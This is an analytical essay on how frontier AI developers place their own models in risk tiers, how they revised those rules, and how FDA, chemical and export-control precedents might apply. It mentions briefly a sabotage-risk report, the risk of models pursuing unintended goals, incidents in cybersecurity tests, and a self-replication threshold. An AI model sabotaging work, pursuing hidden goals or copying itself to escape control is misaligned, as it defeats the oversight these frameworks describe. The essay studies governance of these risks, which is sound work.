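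In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who reviews most of these releases, quotes these results and agrees with the decision. But he calls such judgements "a function of vibes" and asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Each model is a modest improvement on the last, but he expects that someone will eventually find a way round the remaining weaknesses, and he doubts that these tests would catch the jump in advance. One of the test's findings supports that doubt, since some of the teams' difficulties came from the software around the model, which Anthropic or its customers could improve without a new model.

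For AI research, the main question is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, so that two years' worth happens in one. If better algorithms and more computing normally multiply a developer's effective computing power by 9 each year, doubling the pace would multiply it by 81 in a year. Nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI, so the developer has to estimate it.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, learn of it afterwards. They must approve it in advance only if the company's case rests largely on the argument that rivals' models create much of the same risk anyway. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide and a board committee oversees them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier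 Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework's latest version, welcomes the new levels but finds the governance section thin, with much left to internal judgement.

Outsiders have a limited role. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, unpaid and with ten working days of remote access. METR wrote the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a regular Risk Report only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the AI-research threshold and omits information readers need to judge the risk. Those reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their disagreements.

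### The decisions so far

| Date | Model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic applies its third safety level, ASL-3, as a precaution |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's first High rating for biology and chemistry, also a precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's first High rating for cybersecurity |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Below the AI-research threshold, though hard to rule out |
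| August 2026 | Astra | OpenAI can't rule out Critical for cybersecurity |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty" |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1 but not CB-2 |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not CB-2, and not past the AI-research threshold |

Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 without establishing that the model could help people make weapons. It did so because it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. OpenAI was also cautious with ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe biological harm. Both developers were more cautious than REACH, which leaves a chemical in the lightest tier when its risk is in doubt.

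OpenAI also acted quickly on Astra, announcing its doubts in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the day after reaching that conclusion, while the model was still unreleased.

Developers in doubt have not always chosen the stricter tier. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached its AI-research threshold was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like, but still placed Opus 4.6 below the threshold. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, much as the stricter tier would have required. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the release but thought the process was "breaking down".

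Anthropic has treated CB-2 in a similar way. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the report that accompanies the model, explains that the model had several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The company nevertheless released it with expanded biological safeguards, which appear very similar to those its policy prescribes for CB-2. In effect, these models are in an interim tier with many of the stricter tier's protections. That is a sensible response to uncertainty, but Anthropic has no set date or test for ending the interim tier.

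The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic told American securities regulators that it had met the AI-research threshold "based on what we expect from future models", though it did not count Mythos 5.2 itself as meeting it. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both positions can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company expects its research to go. Mowshowitz thinks Mythos 5.2 should have counted too, and cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and perhaps by as much as 3. The threshold is a twofold speedup, which falls within that range, so the estimate can't settle the question.

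Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to keep central logs of all critical AI development and to have an outside expert review its Risk Reports. But the policy's section on outside review requires that review only if a model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic says none has.

### Changes after release

There is no clear public example of a developer moving a model to a stricter level after releasing it. One reason may be that developers release new models so quickly. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026, so evidence about one version tends to affect how the company classifies the next. Its policy also lets new evidence about a model already on sale wait for the next Risk Report, which comes out every three to six months. The company must publish an extra analysis only when it releases a much more capable model, or finds that a model it uses internally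 poses much greater risks.

The closest case to a reclassification is a change in Anthropic's estimate of the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the estimate from "very low" to "low", citing the August Risk Report and recent incidents during cybersecurity tests. The change did not move any model over a threshold.

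American export controls changed the status of two models that had already been released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access to both on 12 June 2026 after a government directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. It had published their system card three days earlier. The two are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is limited to approved users. According to the timeline in *Fable 6 The Return of the King*, Anthropic widened its filters, the government lifted the controls on Mythos on 26 June and on Fable on 30 June, and access to Fable resumed worldwide on 1 July. The pressure for these changes came from officials, not from Anthropic's own risk tiers.

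### How developers changed their own rules

In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI policy research institute. Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times, between October 2024 and July 2026.

Anthropic's 2024 revision added a threshold for models' ability to do AI research and turned an older threshold, for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, into a "checkpoint" that only prompted further tests. It replaced fixed tests with a general duty to show that a model is far enough from each threshold, and lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic admitted that its latest round was three days late and that some tests had not used basic techniques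 for bringing out a model's full abilities.

In May 2025, eight days before it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The company argued that the main danger at this level came from many users getting around the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little risk. The argument is reasonable, but the timing shows how easily a company can adjust a tier just before it has to comply with it.

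The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic revised its scaling policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to carry out the industry-wide measures alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

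In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal defence of the change, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. Karnofsky grants that people could easily have thought the policy was more binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

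In Dawson and Segerson's model, a firm keeps up its voluntary effort when a rival does nothing, but only because both face the threat of a tax. Anthropic faced no comparable penalty if the industry fell short, which helps to explain its retreat. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a model past the AI-research threshold, or if all its close rivals have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Both conditions require clear evidence of what competitors are doing, which would be hard to get.

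Some of the 2026 changes made the rules stricter. Anthropic now has to publish Risk Reports, set itself public safety goals and disclose when it removes information from a report. In April it gave the Trust power to demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Its July revision of the AI-research threshold is harder to class as stricter or looser. Suppose progress used to be ninefold a year, and a chip shortage would now cut it to threefold without AI's help. If AI brings it back to ninefold, AI has doubled the pace, since a ninefold gain equals two threefold gains, but the threshold isn't met because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that progress in this case might continue at the same rate, whereas the threshold is for progress that keeps accelerating.

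OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on manipulation. OpenAI's 2025 revision stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported, and left it to the company's ordinary usage rules. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical level for it. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the revision sharpened the framework's focus and strengthened its requirements. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new structure clearer but not much of a commitment, because it generally doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

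### The case for and against self-classification

Developers know more about their models than anyone else. They can test versions without safeguards, see how people inside the company use the models, and begin testing before training ends, whereas METR had ten days for its evaluation. They can also change a model's risk tier within a day or two, while the FDA's reclassifications have often taken years. In 2025 they moved models to higher tiers solely because they were uncertain about the risk, which few regulators have the power to do.

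A company that puts its model in a stricter tier may lose sales to a rival that doesn't. The company also chooses the threshold, interprets the tests and can rewrite the rules, and nobody outside can overrule it. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had the same weakness in its early years, with poor results.

Developers' knowledge and speed are good reasons for them to run the tests, but weaker reasons for them to make the final decision. Medical device makers also run their own trials, but the FDA decides whether the results are good enough.

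### Laws that require a framework

Some laws now make parts of these frameworks mandatory. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any material change. Fines run up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the revenue from a leading model. New York's law has similar requirements and takes effect in January 2027. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice must also have a framework. GovAI describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for all three regimes, so this is another case of law following a voluntary code.

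These American laws leave the thresholds and safeguards largely to the company. A developer that is legally bound by its promises has a reason to promise less, or to separate its legal promises from its voluntary ones. Anthropic now covers legal requirements in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May for California's law and the EU code, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. A company could therefore probably drop some voluntary commitments without breaking any legal one.

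Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. As of 4 December 2026 there were three main proposals, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, taking the final decision away from developers. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

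## Which findings apply to AI systems that change after release

All three bills in Congress would let a regulator block an AI model, much as the FDA can block a device. Whether the FDA's experience would help such a regulator depends on how closely AI resembles the products the agency oversees, and people disagree about that.

### The case for copying drug and device rules

In October 2026, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called for an approval system for AI like the FDA's (Shibu 2026, *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). *Certified Safe* (2024) had already described what such a system might look like, based mainly on US certification of new aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a model above a large computing threshold. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to meet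 each one. If the model passed, the regulator would set the conditions for selling it and the safety measures to follow afterwards.

*Certified Safe* gives reasons to expect this to work. Few companies can afford to train such models, and they all do it in much the same way. Developers also know far more about their models than the government does, and would have to share that knowledge to get approval. The history of vaginal mesh supports this last point, because the FDA had to order the studies comparing it with other repairs.

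The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, finds that general-purpose models are at least as complex as Class III medical devices, and more novel. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) treats new chemicals, pesticides and toxins as a better comparison because they spread widely and quickly and are hard to clean up, whereas the harm from a plane crash or a reactor test is usually more local.

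Supporters also point to a 1937 case in which an American company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after testing only its flavour, appearance and smell. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required evidence that new drugs were safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that governments should act on AI before a similar disaster. The 1998 satellite law is another reason to act early, since Congress wrote it during a scandal and largely missed the cause.

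### The case against

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that fixed rules need a fairly stable class of products that cause well-understood problems, and that AI is too varied and changes too fast for them. A ban on using race as a variable, for example, won't stop a model from discriminating by postcode. They would instead require each company to write a plan for finding and reducing its own risks, keep it up to date and open it to auditors. They cite evidence that toxic air pollution fell in American states that required pollution-prevention planning, and that foodborne illness fell after food companies had to plan for safety.

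Those were legal duties, so they are more encouraging precedents than the early years of Responsible Care. But Coglianese and Crum's approach still needs tiers. They want stricter requirements, in some cases including official approval of the company's plan, for more dangerous tools and for tools with a bad record. Someone has to decide which tools are dangerous and change that decision when the tools change.

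The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* makes the narrower objection that the FDA's approach works better for a particular application than for the underlying model. Officials can test whether an application does its job safely, but for the model they would have to identify every possible harm in advance. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that people disagree more about what an AI test should measure than about what a clinical trial should measure.

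The two sides are partly talking about different products. A hiring tool is much like a medical device, with one purpose, a known group of people it could harm and errors that can be counted. A general-purpose model is more like an industrial chemical used in thousands of other products. Findings about devices should therefore apply best to AI systems, and findings about chemicals to AI models.

### Differences that change the findings

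Anthropic released three versions of its Mythos model between June and November 2026, about one every eleven weeks. Rogers found that device recalls began to fall about seven years after the FDA moved devices to a lower class. Researchers could not run that study on a product that lasts eleven weeks, but they could study a type of system, such as hiring tools, just as the FDA classifies types of device rather than individual products. With such frequent releases, a bad version may soon disappear, although the next version can have the same fault.

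An AI model also has many uses. The FDA could move mesh for vaginal prolapse to Class III and leave mesh for abdominal repairs in Class II because surgeons used mesh for only a few operations. The EU's committees had to assess PFAS one use at a time, and some uses were still unresolved after years of work. Classifying by use works when officials can list the uses. They can realistically list uses such as hiring or medical diagnosis, but not everything people do with a chatbot.

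Approval before sale relies on people using the same product the regulator tested. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that the risks of agents often appear when someone gives them new abilities or uses them in a new setting, which may have little to do with their original purpose. Surgeons in the 1990s also repurposed a product when they cut hernia mesh into shapes for a different operation, but a company can connect an agent to its payroll in an afternoon. This makes approval less useful for agents and monitoring after release more important.

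AI can be easier or harder to withdraw than a device, depending on who holds the weights. Anthropic could suspend access to Fable 5 and restore it within three weeks, which no maker of implants could do, but nobody can withdraw published weights. Suppose, in the two-error formula, that a wrongly light tier causes 9 units of loss a year and a wrongly strict one causes 1. If officials can correct either mistake within a month, they should choose the strict tier when the chance of harm exceeds 10%. If the weights are public and people keep using them for five years, a wrongly light tier causes 45 units of loss, while a month in a wrongly strict tier still causes about 0.08. The cut-off then falls to about 0.2%. The evidence from devices that officials can release products first and correct the tier later therefore doesn't apply to published weights.

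The last difference is that data on harm are scarcer for AI. Injury reports captured only a small part of the harm from prolapse mesh, but a woman with exposed mesh has symptoms, whereas a job applicant may never learn that software ranked them last. Mooghali and colleagues' idea of reviewing a device's class after a set number of serious recalls can't work for AI until somebody counts the equivalent of recalls. Officials would also need a standard for judging that count, and according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major AI framework has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms.

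### Findings that carry over

Thresholds for AI are likely to become outdated, as those for computers did, though the EU's may come to cover too few products instead of too many. Companies also design products to fit under a limit, as Nvidia did with its chips for China. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) predicts the same of AI companies, which could split up or rebrand a high-risk system without making it much safer. For example, a company might split a hiring tool into a summariser, a scorer and a sorter that each look harmless.

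Companies are likely to avoid changing legacy products in AI too, because the AI Act's exemption, like the EU's device rules, rewards them for leaving a design unchanged. Interim arrangements may also last a long time, since Anthropic has set no end date for the one at its higher biological threshold.

Regulators also need data from products in use, and AI companies don't yet collect much of it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release, a poor figure for a field with an experienced regulator. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends copying the US and EU databases of drug side effects, which are meant for finding a few severe cases among many minor ones. Regulators run those databases,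 so a company can't decide which reports about its product are included.

### A writing assistant that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells a writing assistant, built on another developer's language model, that helps office workers draft letters. The assistant is not high-risk under the AI Act. Early in 2028 the company adds a feature that reads and compares all the documents in a folder. Some customers' personnel departments then load CVs and ask the assistant to rank them.

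The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so no official has to reclassify the assistant. Its risk tier depends on what the customer and the vendor do.

| What happens | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Staff ask for summaries of CVs and rank the applicants themselves | Unclear |
| Staff ask for a systematic comparison of the applicants' skills and degrees | Unclear |
| The customer builds a tool that returns a ranked shortlist | High-risk, and the customer becomes the provider |
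| The vendor advertises the assistant for shortlisting | High-risk, and the vendor is the provider |

The first three rows follow examples from Schnurr (2026), *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, written for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users of general-purpose tools into providers. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that even when a person makes the final decision, a system may still be high-risk if its output heavily influences which candidates go forward.

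In the third row, the customer has to assess, document and monitor a product it did not build. The vendor must help unless it has ruled out high-risk uses. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* shows that since July 2026 this help has included explaining known failures and allowing access for testing.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an assistant that its vendor presents as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the vendor consistently excludes high-risk uses. Under that standard, excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the vendor's advertising promotes them. The wording of a sales page could therefore decide whether the vendor must do one assessment or several hundred employers must each do their own. The first seems much better, because the vendor understands the product and the employers don't.

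An employer that starts ranking applicants in January 2028 has the provider's duties at once, while one that built the same tool in November 2027 apparently has none until the design changes significantly. That could happen soon, because the vendor keeps updating the assistant, but no court has yet decided how large an update must be to count as significant.

Later updates also cause trouble for an employer that has become the provider, because it is legally responsible for a system that the vendor can change every few weeks. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, Schnurr explains, the change may count as a substantial modification, depending on what the first assessment anticipated.

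### The same change at the speed of older regimes

The assistant legally changes tier on the day the customer changes its purpose. Chemicals, devices and satellites changed tier only after a decision by officials or legislators, and an AI use in an area the Act doesn't cover would also need one. The table shows how long the older decisions took and how many versions of the assistant would have been released in that time, at a rate of one every eleven weeks.

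| Precedent | Time | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| DBDPE, from consultation to the Candidate List | Just over 4 months | 2 |
| Prolapse mesh, from formal proposal to Class III | 1 year 8 months | 8 |
| Satellites, from launch failure to the Munitions List | About 3 years | 14 |
| Titanium dioxide, from French proposal to labels | 5 years 5 months | 26 |
| Prolapse mesh, from first warning to Class III | 7 years 3 months | 34 |

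The shortest of these times excludes the preparation of the case, and the process it measures led only to a duty to disclose. Moving satellites back to the lighter list took another 15 years, long enough for about 71 versions. The version counts are illustrative because they assume a leading developer's pace of model releases, and the vendor of a writing assistant might update it more or less often.

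By the time officials decided, most of their evidence would concern versions that nobody used any more. Evidence about the type of use would stay relevant longer. If twenty successive versions of a system ranked older applicants lower, officials would have reason to suspect that the next one would too.

Governments can act much faster than this. The Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia took effect at once, and the directive on Fable 5 came three days after Anthropic published the model's system card. But the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that nobody outside knew what had made the model too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough. Cato opposes approval before sale for AI but considers the FDA's process more predictable. An EU regulator that explained so little would probably lose in court, where the titanium dioxide classification failed because a committee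 had not explained its choice of one density.

### Remedies and their precedents

Regulators could put a product whose risk is in doubt in an interim tier, and the United States has tried two kinds. Old Class III medical devices stayed in a light interim tier for up to four decades without their manufacturers producing the evidence that might have ended it. The Commerce Department's temporary classification for new technologies is strict and lapses after a year unless officials extend it, as they did for satellite-image software. The objection to this approach is that a dangerous product escapes control if officials are slow. For AI, an interim tier would need an end date and a duty to supply data. It would also have to cover a product line, because a single version would be out of date before the year was up.

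Fixed review dates have a poor record when nothing happens to those who miss them. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to settle the class of its old devices by December 1995, but the agency did not finish until 2019. The AI Act requires the Commission to review its list of high-risk uses every year, and the Commission was already late with its guidelines on classification. Deadlines worked better when companies lost something by missing them. When the deadline for makers of vaginal mesh to apply for approval passed, the FDA ordered the last company selling it for rectocele (a bulge of the rectum into the back wall of the vagina) to stop. However, a short deadline for companies is no use if officials take years to read the applications.

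Officials can also approve changes in advance, as the FDA has done for device software through predetermined change control plans. There is too little public evidence to say whether devices with such plans are safer. Schnurr illustrates one weakness with a hospital where one program scores patients' risk before surgery and another maker's program uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. An update to the first program, within its approved plan, changes what a high score means. The second program, though unchanged, may then miss patients who are getting worse. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that developers share planned changes with everyone further along the supply chain. This would help the hospital, and also the employer in the hiring example, who otherwise learns about an update when it arrives. Providers may also write their plans very broadly, particularly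 where they assess themselves.

Duties triggered by use work best for a product with many purposes, and the AI Act already has them. The closest precedent is the American rule on intrusion software, which depends largely on who is buying and why. The Commerce Department expected it to require few licence applications, so a rule of this kind can leave most users alone. But such duties work only if someone knows about the use. An employer may not know what its personnel department does with a writing assistant, and the vendor may have promised not to monitor it. An AI agent could begin sorting applicants without anyone choosing that purpose, and Schnurr doubts that the Act's rule on changes of purpose suits this case. Requiring vendors to watch for a few listed uses, such as ranking job applicants, would partly solve this problem but somewhat reduce customers' privacy.

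The last candidate is a voluntary code that becomes binding on a date fixed in advance. No regime described here has done exactly this. Britain came closest when it made parts of a voluntary code for smart devices law. Many of the manufacturers surveyed were still not ready shortly before the deadline. EPA's voluntary programme for nanomaterials had no such date, and a binding rule took more than nine years.

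Legislators can move a date, as they did with the AI Act's high-risk duties. A date can also weaken the incentive to follow a voluntary code. In Segerson and Miceli's model, a company accepts such a code to avoid a law, so if the law is coming anyway, it has little reason to do more than prepare. A conditional date would keep the incentive. For example, legislators could make a code binding on 1 January 2029 unless, by then, companies with 90% of the market are following it and outside auditors have confirmed this.

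American policy on frontier models shows what can happen without a date or a condition. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) describes a voluntary draft order from May 2026 that would have given the government access to new models for 90 days before release. One clause ruled out reading it as a licensing scheme. President Trump postponed the signing, and a voluntary scheme followed. In June the government used export controls to restrict two models from a company that said it had worked with officials on testing. The Cato Institute called the result "a licensing system in disguise". Companies lacked both the freedom of a voluntary code and the notice and right of appeal that usually come with a binding one.
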